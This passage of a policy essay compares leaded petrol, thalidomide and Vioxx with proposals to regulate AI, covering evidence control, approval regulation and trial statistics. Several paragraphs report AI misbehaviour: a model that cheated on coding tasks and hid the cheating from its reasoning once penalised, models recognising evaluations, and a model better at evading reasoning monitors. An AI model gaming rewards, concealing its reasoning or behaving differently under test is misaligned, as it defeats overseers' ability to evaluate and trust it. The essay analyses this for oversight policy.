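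The committee had a few months and a small sample, so it could reasonably decline to recommend a ban. A critic who says that it should have banned leaded petrol in 1926 is probably relying on later evidence. But the committee also asked for continued research, which would have cost little compared with the $36 million a year that Midgley expected. The Public Health Service and the company can fairly be blamed for ignoring that request, whatever the research would have found. Hayhurst can be judged on his own documents. He wrote an unsigned editorial vouching for the "complete safety" of the public while he was a paid consultant to Ethyl, and he privately expressed doubts only days before the conference.

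### Why the companies carried on

In *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?*, the business scholars Le Menestrel and Rode look for reasons across the European Environment Agency's cases. The first reason they give is that in virtually every case the companies expected to earn more by continuing. Standard management methods count harm to outsiders only if it might lead to a lawsuit, a regulation or a boycott. Consumers rarely punish a company over a danger they haven't heard of. Regulators often depend on the company for information, and some also have a duty to promote the industry they police.

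People tend to read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them, often without noticing. A former president of Manville, the American asbestos company, said that its managers at every level had been unwilling or unable to believe in the long-term consequences of hazards they knew about.

Le Menestrel and Rode warn that blaming business with hindsight "may not always be constructive". Some managers believe in good faith that a warning is too weak to act on. The chapter recommends that public bodies openly describe the temptations each industry faces, so that managers find them harder to deny. It also mentions bonds, under which a company deposits money against possible damage before it starts. Manville later became more cautious. In 1986 it labelled its fibreglass as a possible cause of cancer, against its lawyers' wishes, and did well commercially. About five years later, the evidence proved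 too weak to justify the label.

This caution applies more to some of Ethyl's actions than to others. Le Menestrel and Rode distinguish decisions about a product from "political actions", by which a company tries to change what the public and regulators believe. Continuing to sell leaded petrol in 1926, after a committee of experts had found no grounds for a ban, could have been an honest mistake. Demanding the right to approve a government laboratory's drafts is much harder to explain as an honest mistake, since a company confident in its product would have gained more from an independent result.

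### Who holds the evidence about AI

Casper and colleagues see the beginnings of the same arrangement in AI. Their main example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant released in February 2023, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published an account of the technical and management decisions that caused them. They also point out that technology companies produce or fund much of the academic research on AI, and that lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down because an opponent could use the document in court.

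Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by prohibiting a use, while process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register a model or report an accident. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their list of fifteen measures includes risk assessments by independent third parties, reports on how people use a system after release, protection for whistleblowers, and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety records with another's. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the measures in February 2025, and the United States one.

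The history of leaded petrol supports them on this point. The 1925 resolution was in effect a process rule that called for a publicly funded inquiry by independent experts and a public report. Continuing the government's inquiry would have cost little, even if lead had proved harmless.

The people they criticise have a better case than the comparison with tobacco suggests. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy on it. The restriction to highly committal policy matters because a government that bans a kind of model on a mistaken theory may lose the model's benefits and find the ban hard to reverse. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. They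 also called for monitoring and incident reporting, and asked policymakers to look into transparency requirements.

Casper and colleagues reply that these proposals are too vague to tell when they have been met, and that the article gave regulators no particular role in the monitoring. They add that the article did not disclose five of its seventeen authors' ties to AI companies. A later note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Disclosure matters here for the same reason it mattered with Hayhurst, but an undisclosed interest does not make an argument wrong, and Hayhurst's failed because two years was too short to detect a slow poison.

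Both groups would demand strong evidence for drastic restrictions and want more information about AI systems. They differ mainly over whether the law should compel companies to provide that information, and how much doing so would cost. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a few extra models practically negligible. This is plausible, but it is less obvious that independent audits would cost so little.

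The bigger difficulty for the comparison is that in 1925 everyone agreed lead was poisonous and argued about the dose, while there is no comparable record for the most extreme fears about AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of how likely these fears are to come true are meaningless without past data to check them against. Leaded petrol is therefore a better argument for rules that produce evidence than for bans.

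One of those rules, the whistleblower protection that Casper and colleagues propose, may be too narrow. It covers people who report violations of the regulations. Henderson lost his contract with the Bureau of Mines soon after he criticised its arrangement with GM, and he was objecting to a bad arrangement, not reporting a broken rule. If an AI company today dismissed a researcher for telling an outside evaluator about a worrying result, and nobody had broken a regulation, the researcher might get no protection.

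### Where the parallel weakens

AI companies control the evidence less than Ethyl did, partly because they publish some findings that embarrass them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reported that one of the company's models had cheated on programming tasks during training. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it stopped mentioning the cheating but often still cheated. Ethyl's contract with the Bureau of Mines was meant to prevent this sort of publication. But AI companies still choose what to publish, and readers can't tell how many such findings stay private.

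Second, outsiders can test a model as soon as it is released. Patterson took years to develop a laboratory clean enough to measure lead properly, whereas ordinary users discovered Bing Chat's threats by typing to it. No company could keep control of that evidence for forty years. Yet those users could see only what the system did, and they still don't know why. Outsiders also cannot test unreleased models, including those a company uses internally. The closest match to lead would be a slow effect on people who use AI for years, for instance on how children learn. An afternoon of questioning a model would not reveal that effect, and the companies hold most of the records that would help.

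## Thalidomide and the proposals to license AI like a drug

The Ethyl Corporation could sell leaded petrol until somebody else proved that it harmed the public. Modern drug laws instead use approval regulation, which puts the burden of proof on the producer and bans the sale of a product until a public body has accepted the evidence on it. Defenders of this system often cite thalidomide, a sedative that injured thousands of children before they were born. Some people want governments to regulate AI models the same way.

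### Four years on sale

Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company that made penicillin, synthesised thalidomide in 1954 and developed it as a safer alternative to barbiturates, common sleeping pills that were deadly in overdose. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* reports that the drug sedated animals and seldom killed them, even at high doses. In 1956 the company extended these results to humans and printed leaflets recommending thalidomide for a long list of complaints, including anxiety, tuberculosis and premature ejaculation. The leaflets also recommended it to pregnant women. West German pharmacies began selling it without prescription in 1957 as Contergan, and it eventually reached 46 countries. Many women took it for morning sickness, and some got it as free samples from their doctors.

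It is still unclear how far Grünenthal fell below the standards of its day. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports the company's position that it tested the drug as was customary at the time, but adds that people still dispute which tests it ran and when it learned of the birth defects. Mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, so even a test on pregnant mice might have missed the danger. But doctors had known since the 1940s that German measles could damage an embryo, and since the early 1950s that at least one drug could. In 1962 a pharmacologist at the British distributor gave thalidomide to pregnant rabbits and produced limb defects like those in the children. Grünenthal could have run that experiment in 1956, though it would have needed some luck to choose a sensitive species.

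The first published warnings about thalidomide concerned nerve symptoms. At the end of 1960 the British Medical Journal printed a short letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had taken the drug for eight months to two years. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, the patients had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold and pale toes, cramps at night and sometimes poor coordination. The symptoms subsided when they stopped taking the drug.

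Meanwhile, doctors in several countries were seeing babies with a very rare defect in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, so the hand or foot grows close to the body. Two of them independently traced it to thalidomide in 1961. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride reported severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with about 1.5% of all babies. In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz questioned the mothers of affected children about their pregnancies. Some had thought the pill too harmless to mention and remembered it only when he asked about it by name.

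Questioning of this kind can mislead, because the mother of an injured child searches her memory harder than other mothers do. The link to thalidomide was clear despite this problem because the defect was so unusual and so many of the mothers had taken the same pill. This method would have been much less likely to catch a drug that slightly raised the rate of a common defect. Even McBride was later wrong when he accused Bendectin, another morning-sickness drug.

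Lenz told Grünenthal of his suspicion in mid-November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug before the end of the month. By then thalidomide had injured at least 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany, and caused an unknown number of miscarriages. It damaged eyes, ears, hearts and kidneys as well as limbs, and up to 40% of the severely affected children died in infancy.

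The length of the delay therefore depends on which warning the critic starts from. The response came about eleven months after Florence's letter on nerve damage, but less than two weeks after Lenz's warning about birth defects, which was far faster than the response to asbestos. Most of the delay came before anyone had connected the drug to birth defects. Thalidomide does its damage between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation, so the injury was visible within nine months of the dose, and a country that counted birth defects might have noticed the increase long before 1961. The strongest criticism of the West German authorities is that they had no means of finding out. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* blames the absence of an effective drug law, a government friendly to industry, and poor communication between scientists and doctors.

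### What Frances Kelsey asked

In September 1960 an American company, Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the month before. The law at the time let a company start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. Kelsey judged that the application lacked enough evidence of safety and sent it back. Merrell resubmitted it several times and complained to her superiors.

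Early in 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter and asked Merrell about nerve damage. She asked only afterwards for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had a scientific reason to ask, because she had found in wartime research that rabbit embryos could not break down quinine as adult rabbits do. Merrell still had not given a satisfactory answer when the news came from Germany, and the company withdrew its application in 1962. President Kennedy gave Kelsey an award for averting a disaster.

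Kelsey did not predict the birth defects, and accounts that suggest she did are examples of hindsight bias. Her decision was still sound on the evidence she had. Thalidomide was a sleeping pill with several substitutes, some users were reporting nerve damage, and its maker could not show that long-term use was safe. Outcome bias affects praise as well as blame. Her refusal would have been just as reasonable if the drug had turned out to be harmless to embryos, but nobody would have given her a medal, and some would have remembered her as an obstructive official.

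According to Vargesson, sellers advertised thalidomide as completely safe until it was withdrawn, although reports of nerve damage had appeared soon after its release. It is fair to blame the manufacturer for this, whatever anyone knew about the danger to embryos. Blaming it for knowingly injuring children requires separate evidence of what it had learned and when, which is still disputed.

Kelsey's case also shows how approval regulation can protect people from a harm that nobody has identified. She could withhold approval because the evidence was incomplete, without having a theory of what thalidomide would do to a foetus. This is an advantage over a system in which critics have to prove a specific danger, as Henderson and Hamilton had to with leaded petrol.

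American families were spared because women in other countries took the drug while Kelsey withheld approval, and doctors there found the harm. If every country had waited and then accepted the same rodent tests, the defects would have appeared everywhere at once. Companies often release an AI model in most of the world within days, so a cautious country has little time to learn from what happens elsewhere.

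Thalidomide still reached some Americans after the FDA refused to approve it. The law restricted sales but barely regulated experimental use, and Merrell had distributed tablets to more than a thousand American doctors as a clinical trial. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report proposing approval regulation for AI, attributes 17 abnormal births in the country to thalidomide. Some of the mothers had taken tablets obtained abroad.

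### What the two laws changed

The power Kelsey used came from an earlier disaster. Since 1906 federal law had required honest labels on medicines, and the government could act against a bad drug once it was on the market. In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. He dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and smell, and the company sent out 633 shipments, many of them for children. More than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* describes how reports of deaths led an American Medical Association laboratory to test the medicine's toxicity for the first time, and how the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to collect the 234 gallons that remained.

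Congress, which had been considering a stricter law for some time, passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938. The act required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The elixir is a much easier case for the hindsight critique than thalidomide, because the company had not done a basic toxicity test, which would have revealed the danger.

After thalidomide, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. They extended the time the FDA had to refuse a new drug from 60 days to 180 and gave it more control over clinical trials. They also required companies to prove that a new drug worked.

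This last change had little to do with what had gone wrong, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that the amendments ensured such a disaster would not happen again, and they use the case to support European AI regulation. But the United States had already avoided most of the disaster under the 1938 law. The American experience is good evidence for requiring proof of safety before sale, but much weaker evidence for the requirements Congress added in 1962.

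There is still good reason to test whether a drug works. Every effective drug has risks, and a regulator can't decide whether they are acceptable without knowing the benefit. The European Environment Agency's twelve lessons include similar advice.

### The drug lag

The stricter rules also had drawbacks, which economists and doctors began to measure in the 1970s. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching American patients had fallen from more than forty a year before the amendments to about sixteen a year afterwards. Even after counting the money patients saved by not buying useless drugs, he found that they had lost as much as they would have from a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British doctors had more of the new drugs and often got them years earlier, a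 gap that became known as the drug lag. He later estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year.

Defenders of the FDA replied that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. This is a strong objection to Peltzman's comparison of the years before and after the law. It has less force against Wardell, who compared two countries over the same period. The defenders also pointed out that counting new drugs gives a worthless drug the same weight as a valuable one. The FDA applied the new standard to about 3,400 products already on the market and eventually judged around three in ten ineffective.

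Practolol supports both sides, because approving it quickly would have saved many people and seriously injured others. Later trials confirmed that drugs of its type save lives after a heart attack, so American patients probably did die because of the delay. But practolol turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen in some patients, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

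Governments kept strict approval despite the drug lag. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how European countries, which had long accepted weaker trials and shorter data summaries, moved towards the American standard. Many observers now consider Europe stricter. This shift doesn't prove that strict approval prevents more deaths than it causes, because politicians respond to scandals, and slow approvals rarely lead to one. The FDA meanwhile found ways to approve drugs faster. It now often accepts early measures, such as tumour shrinkage, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer, and since 1992 companies have paid fees that fund its reviews.

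The drug lag shows that the hindsight critique is incomplete. The parents of a child injured by thalidomide could name the drug and its maker, but when a patient dies of a disease because a good medicine arrived two years late, the family may never learn that the medicine existed. Histories of disasters therefore record the harm from approving too soon in far more detail than the harm from approving too late. An official who expects to be judged by such histories has a reason to delay approval even when delay causes more deaths.

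### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" several years before ChatGPT. The idea became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. At the same hearing, the psychologist Gary Marcus called for a regime like the FDA's. Opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied that licensing would cause technological stagnation. In 2026, the US government announced an officially voluntary framework for testing AI models before release.

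*Certified Safe* gives one of the most detailed schemes, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would apply to any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would first apply for permission to train the model, stating how capable it expected the model to become and how it would protect the model from theft. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to demonstrate each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy it and which safety measures had to continue after deployment.

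The scheme starts before training because a finished model can do harm even if it is never sold. The report lists unauthorized use inside the developer's company as one of the main difficulties. The 1938 law had a similar gap, which let Merrell give thalidomide to patients in a clinical trial although the company was not allowed to sell it.

Carpenter and Ezell, both of Harvard, ask what makes approval regulation possible and take no position on whether it is a good policy for drugs. In their account, it combines the power to require tests with the power to veto the product based on the results. A law that only requires companies to report their tests does not qualify. The combination works partly because a drug company always has more products coming, so it has a strong reason to test thoroughly and deal honestly with a regulator it will soon need again.

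Carpenter and Ezell then list the conditions that drug regulators rely on and find many of them weak or absent in AI. Drug regulators know what the product is, which companies make it and when trials are taking place. They have established methods for measuring harm, and few companies can develop a new drug in secret. Carpenter and Ezell stress that AI might come to meet these conditions, much as drug regulation developed over most of a century. But they also recognize that the worst outcome might occur while regulators are still learning. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter suggested that rules on AI may be easier to reverse than rules elsewhere. If so, a government could try a limited approval system and drop it if it failed.

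The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, brought together specialists in drug regulation and AI for *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The report takes no position on whether there should be a new agency. It mainly argues that the FDA's greatest achievement was to produce knowledge. Before companies needed the agency's approval, they had little reason to find out how their drugs worked. The requirement led to decades of research, and the FDA's staff analyse the companies' data themselves and sometimes reach different conclusions.

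Drug-style licensing would have barred Ethyl from resuming sales of leaded petrol in 1926 until it had produced convincing studies of exhaust, and would have let government scientists examine the raw data. They might have discovered that Kehoe's samples were contaminated. Licensing would not have solved the whole problem, because the company would still have chosen the researchers and run the experiments. The AI Now Institute itself warns that an agency funded by industry fees may come to depend on the companies it reviews, and that the cost of approval can protect large firms from smaller competitors.

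If the main benefit of licensing is evidence, a government can get some of it without a veto, through process rules like those Casper and colleagues propose. The institute would reply that companies comply best when they cannot sell otherwise, and that rich technology firms treat fines as a running cost. This argument about incentives is convincing, but it leaves open whether anybody yet knows what evidence an AI developer should have to produce.

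### How a model differs from a molecule

A tablet of thalidomide made in 1961 contained the same molecule as one made in 1957, so every patient report added to the evidence on a single product. An AI model is much easier to change, because developers and customers can train it further on new examples or connect it to software that lets it act on a computer. Either change can make it more dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell ask when a modified model should count as a new product that needs its own approval.

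The pace of releases makes this a practical problem. When OpenAI releases an important model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. In 2026, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. All four came out within 75 days, less than half the time the 1962 amendments gave the FDA to consider one drug. A regulator could exempt small updates, but it would first need a reliable way to tell which updates were small.

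A drug also has a stated use and an endpoint, the agreed result that a trial measures, such as survival or tumour size. The AI Now Institute points out that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test in this way. People use the same model to write software, discuss an illness and plan a holiday, and nobody can list all the uses in advance. The institute therefore thinks FDA methods fit best for specific applications of AI, and suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide for the underlying models.

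The law partly created this difference, however. Grünenthal's leaflets presented thalidomide as a remedy for almost everything, and drugs came to have narrow, tested uses because regulators required them. A government could likewise require an AI company to name the uses it is selling a model for and prove that the model works well for each. That would help a hospital or a bank choose a system. It would do less to address the fears behind most licensing proposals, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack will ignore the approved uses.

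The possible harms of AI are also less familiar than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, how to measure the damage and roughly how often to expect it, and a trial with thousands of patients gives them usable statistics. Regulators have no comparable knowledge of AI's most serious risks. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. People who design tests tend to cover the failures they have already imagined. Drug regulation has the same weakness, since nobody anticipated thalidomide's limb defects, but it now has decades of past failures to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine a terrible outcome.

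AI models are also harder to recall than drugs. In 1937 the FDA's inspectors could collect the remaining bottles of the elixir, and a rejected drug usually goes unused. A model is a set of files that a thief can copy before release. Some developers also publish open weights, model files that anyone can download and that cannot be recalled afterwards. Approval would be the last chance to prevent a mistake with those models, so a regulator would have reason to demand stronger evidence for them than for a model that a company runs on its own computers and can switch off.

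Drug regulators can also rely on doctors, pharmacists and insurers, who may refuse to prescribe or pay for a product they distrust. This protection sometimes fails. Vargesson describes a new group of children injured by thalidomide in Brazil, where doctors use the drug for complications of leprosy and patients have shared their tablets with others. AI models reach their users through far fewer such professionals.

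### Models that recognise a test

Researchers often don't tell the patients and doctors in a drug trial who is receiving the drug, because knowing would affect what they report. The drug itself acts on the body the same way in a trial as at home, but an AI model can behave differently if something in its instructions suggests that it is being tested.

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported an early example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its evaluators that it thought they were testing it and would prefer them to be honest about it. Similar remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still judged the model safe, but called this an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic". OpenAI has since said that awareness of being tested has already affected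 the results of some alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The problem was greater by November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, according to OpenAI's new system card. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that future versions will always recognise when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the finding, which concerns an increase between two models. But a low count of remarks about being tested would not be very reassuring either, since a model may recognise a test without writing so, just as the model in OpenAI's cheating experiment learned to leave cheating out of its written reasoning.

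A model that recognises a test might act just as it would in ordinary use, or it might behave well only because it recognised the test. An approval body would see the same good result in either case. OpenAI accepted a version of this point when it revised the GPT-6 Astra card six days after publication, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

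Thalidomide's animal tests were misleading too, and regulators responded by requiring tests in several species. That remedy lasted because a rabbit's sensitivity to thalidomide does not change from year to year. A more realistic AI test may work only until developers release a model that can distinguish the test from real use. Carpenter and Ezell mention studying the model's internal workings and observing it in real settings as alternatives. Both could supplement the tests, but observation produces most of its evidence after people have started using the model.

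An approval body for AI would therefore have to rely heavily on monitoring after release, where drug regulation has been weakest. The AI Now Institute found that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the agency approved in 2008. The makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

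## Vioxx and the date when the evidence was sufficient

Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because its maker's evidence was incomplete. The FDA accepted Merck's evidence for rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, but Merck withdrew the drug five years later because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Most of the evidence of that risk came from trials with known dates, so researchers can estimate when there was enough to act on. Their estimates range from 2000 to 2004.

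### From approval to withdrawal

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause ulcers and serious bleeding. They block both COX-1, an enzyme that helps protect the stomach lining, and COX-2, a related enzyme that promotes inflammation. Merck designed Vioxx to block only COX-2. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. More than 80 million people eventually took it.

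To show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR with 8,076 rheumatoid arthritis patients. Half took Vioxx and half took naproxen, for about eight months on average. *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?") (Moan, 2005), a defence of the company by a member of its Norwegian staff, reports that Vioxx reduced serious stomach and bowel problems by 54%. But the Vioxx group had more heart attacks.

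The New England Journal of Medicine published the trial in November 2000, reporting 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. The true count for Vioxx was 20. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005) revealed in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of the trial's authors had known about the three missing heart attacks more than four months before publication. The journal's editors had seen the higher figure in FDA data in 2001 but assumed that the authors had learned of it too late to include it.

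Chance was unlikely to explain the difference, even with the lower figure. If the two drugs had been equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 4 would occur about seven times in a thousand trials. But VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Naproxen stops blood platelets from clumping, as low-dose aspirin does, and Moan writes that Merck's earlier trials had found no more heart problems with Vioxx than with placebo or other painkillers.

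If Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks to reduce 20 to 4. With numbers this small, chance could account for some of the gap. Given the margins of error that Curfman and colleagues calculated, naproxen had to prevent at least about 28% of heart attacks to fit the 17-to-4 count, and about 40% to fit the full count. The missing cases therefore made Merck's explanation look more plausible than it was.

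Merck's research chief, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an e-mail that the heart problems "are clearly there" and came from the way the drug worked. Merck replied that Scolnick was recording a first impression on the day the results arrived, according to California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx*. Merck then looked at two placebo trials in Alzheimer's patients and found no increase in risk. The e-mail is good evidence that Merck had thought of the danger, but a first impression does not establish that the company knew the danger was real.

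Merck told regulators and the press about the VIGOR results in March 2000 and asked in June to add them to Vioxx's label. The label did not carry a warning about heart risks until April 2002. In September 2004 APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps from returning, finally compared the drug with placebo for long enough to reveal the risk. *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004) reports that 3.5% of patients on Vioxx had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug within a week of learning this.

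Topol, a cardiologist, wrote that Vioxx's heart risk was discovered "only by happenstance", since the APPROVe trial was about polyps. Moan disputes this, saying APPROVe was one of three placebo trials that Merck had planned to use together to settle whether the drug harmed the heart. Both accounts may be partly right. Merck was collecting the heart data deliberately, but it had not run a trial designed mainly to answer that question, and APPROVe excluded people with heart disease, who were most at risk.

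### Adding the trials in order of date

In November 2004 Peter Jüni of the University of Berne and his colleagues published an analysis in The Lancet that put the date much earlier. They used cumulative meta-analysis, which shows what someone would have concluded at each point in the past by combining all the trials available at that point. KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn* describes the dispute that followed.

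The researchers first list every relevant trial by the date its results became available, whether to a regulator, at a conference or in a journal. They calculate the relative risk in the earliest trial by dividing the risk with the drug by the risk without it. Then they combine that figure with the second trial's, giving more weight to the more precise result, and add each later trial in the same way. The combined figure's margin of error usually narrows as the number of patients grows. By the usual convention, the researchers rule out chance once the margin no longer includes 1, the value at which the drug makes no difference.

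Jüni's team found 18 trials of Vioxx in people with arthritis or back pain. The combined results changed abruptly when they added VIGOR:

| Point in the sequence | Patients | Heart attacks | Probability of a difference this large if Vioxx made none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before VIGOR | 5,193 | 16 | 86% |
| With VIGOR | 13,269 | 40 | 7% |
| With the next trial | 14,247 | 44 | 3.4% |
| End of 2000 | 20,742 | 52 | 1.0% |
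| Last data, October 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.7% |

By the end of 2000, the relative risk of heart attack for patients taking Vioxx in randomized trials was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Jüni's team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years before it did in 2004.

Testing the data again after every trial increases the chance of a false alarm. With ten checks of the growing data, each accepting a 5% chance of error, the chance of condemning a harmless drug is nearly one in five. Jüni's team made sixteen checks. The repetition probably didn't create their result, since the p-value stayed at 0.01 or below after the end of 2000, but a regulator checking hundreds of drugs this way would need a stricter threshold.

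The more serious problem is that the date depends heavily on VIGOR, and so on the dispute about naproxen. The relative risk was 2.9 in the trials that compared Vioxx with naproxen, but 1.04, or almost no difference, in those that compared it with placebo. Jüni's team replied, correctly, that the gap could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't show that Vioxx was worse than placebo. The confidence interval for the placebo figure ran from 0.34 to 3.12, so the drug might have cut the risk to about a third or tripled it.

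To test Merck's explanation directly, the team combined eleven studies and found that naproxen users had only 14% fewer heart attacks, far too small a benefit to explain the VIGOR result. Only one of the eleven studies had appeared by the end of 2000. The trials that pointed to a danger date from 2000, but most of the evidence against Merck's explanation came between 2002 and 2004, so a fair judgment of Merck's decisions in 2000 has to leave out that later evidence.

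### The objections and a second analysis

Merck called Jüni's study neither comprehensive nor new. Moan argued that it combined incompatible data, and quoted the Swedish drug regulator, which had examined the same question and found no grounds for an earlier withdrawal. According to the regulator, no controlled data before APPROVe suggested that Vioxx differed from placebo in its risk of heart attack. Jüni's figure of 1.04 for Vioxx against placebo is consistent with this. The two sides agreed more about the numbers than their conclusions suggest. They disagreed about whether a company should have to withdraw a drug when the comparison with placebo is too small to show whether the drug raises the risk.

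In *Ten lessons to be learned from the withdrawal of Vioxx (rofecoxib)*, Carné and Cruz, two clinical pharmacologists in Barcelona, call it "unfair" to run a cumulative meta-analysis after a withdrawal, because regulators rely on many kinds of evidence, including laboratory work and individual reports. That is a poor excuse for never adding up the trials. Their stronger objection is that a similar analysis of stomach bleeding would probably have led to the withdrawal of several older painkillers years before. Nobody ran that analysis, because those drugs had not become a scandal. Even a sound method can give a distorted picture when researchers use it only on products already known to be harmful.

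Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues later avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that they had access to six unpublished trials that lawsuits had brought to light. Merck had never disclosed the data on over a third of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe. Ross's team counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots. By December 2000 the relative risk was 2.18, but the confidence interval still included 1. By June 2001 the relative risk was 1.35 and had just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

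In *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, Merck's spokesman, Rogers, pointed out that the lawyers suing Merck had paid the researchers as consultants. He also complained that the researchers counted electrocutions, infections and injuries, as well as events long after patients had stopped taking the drug. The payments are a good reason to check the work. The electrocutions are a weaker objection, because unrelated deaths should be about equally common in both groups of a randomised trial, so including them would normally make a real difference look smaller. Late events are harder to interpret, since they could reflect lasting damage or have nothing to do with the drug.

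How much evidence is sufficient also depends on the action. By the middle of 2000 Merck and the FDA had a large difference that chance could not easily explain, a possible biological mechanism, and other painkillers that patients could take instead. That justified a prominent warning and a large placebo trial in people at risk of heart disease, so it is fair to criticise the two-year wait for the warning and the absence of such a trial. The case for withdrawal in 2000 is weaker, because it relied on rejecting an explanation that few people had tested, and Vioxx did spare some patients serious bleeding. By mid-2001 the case was stronger, but only for someone who could see all of Merck's data.

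### How many patients it takes to see a heart attack

Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. Suppose 0.5% of a doctor's patients have one each year, and a new drug doubles the risk. With 100 patients on the drug, the doctor would expect one heart attack a year instead of one every two years. The doctor would be unlikely to notice the change, and each heart attack would have an ordinary explanation, such as age or smoking.

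A trial can detect it, but only if it is large. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the drug and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With p₁ = 0.005 and p₂ = 0.01, the formula gives:

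n = 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 4,700

The trial would need about 4,700 people in each group, all followed for a year, and the expected number of heart attacks would be roughly 23 in one group and 47 in the other. If the trial lasted only six weeks, as several of Merck's early trials did, it would need about 41,000 people in each group.

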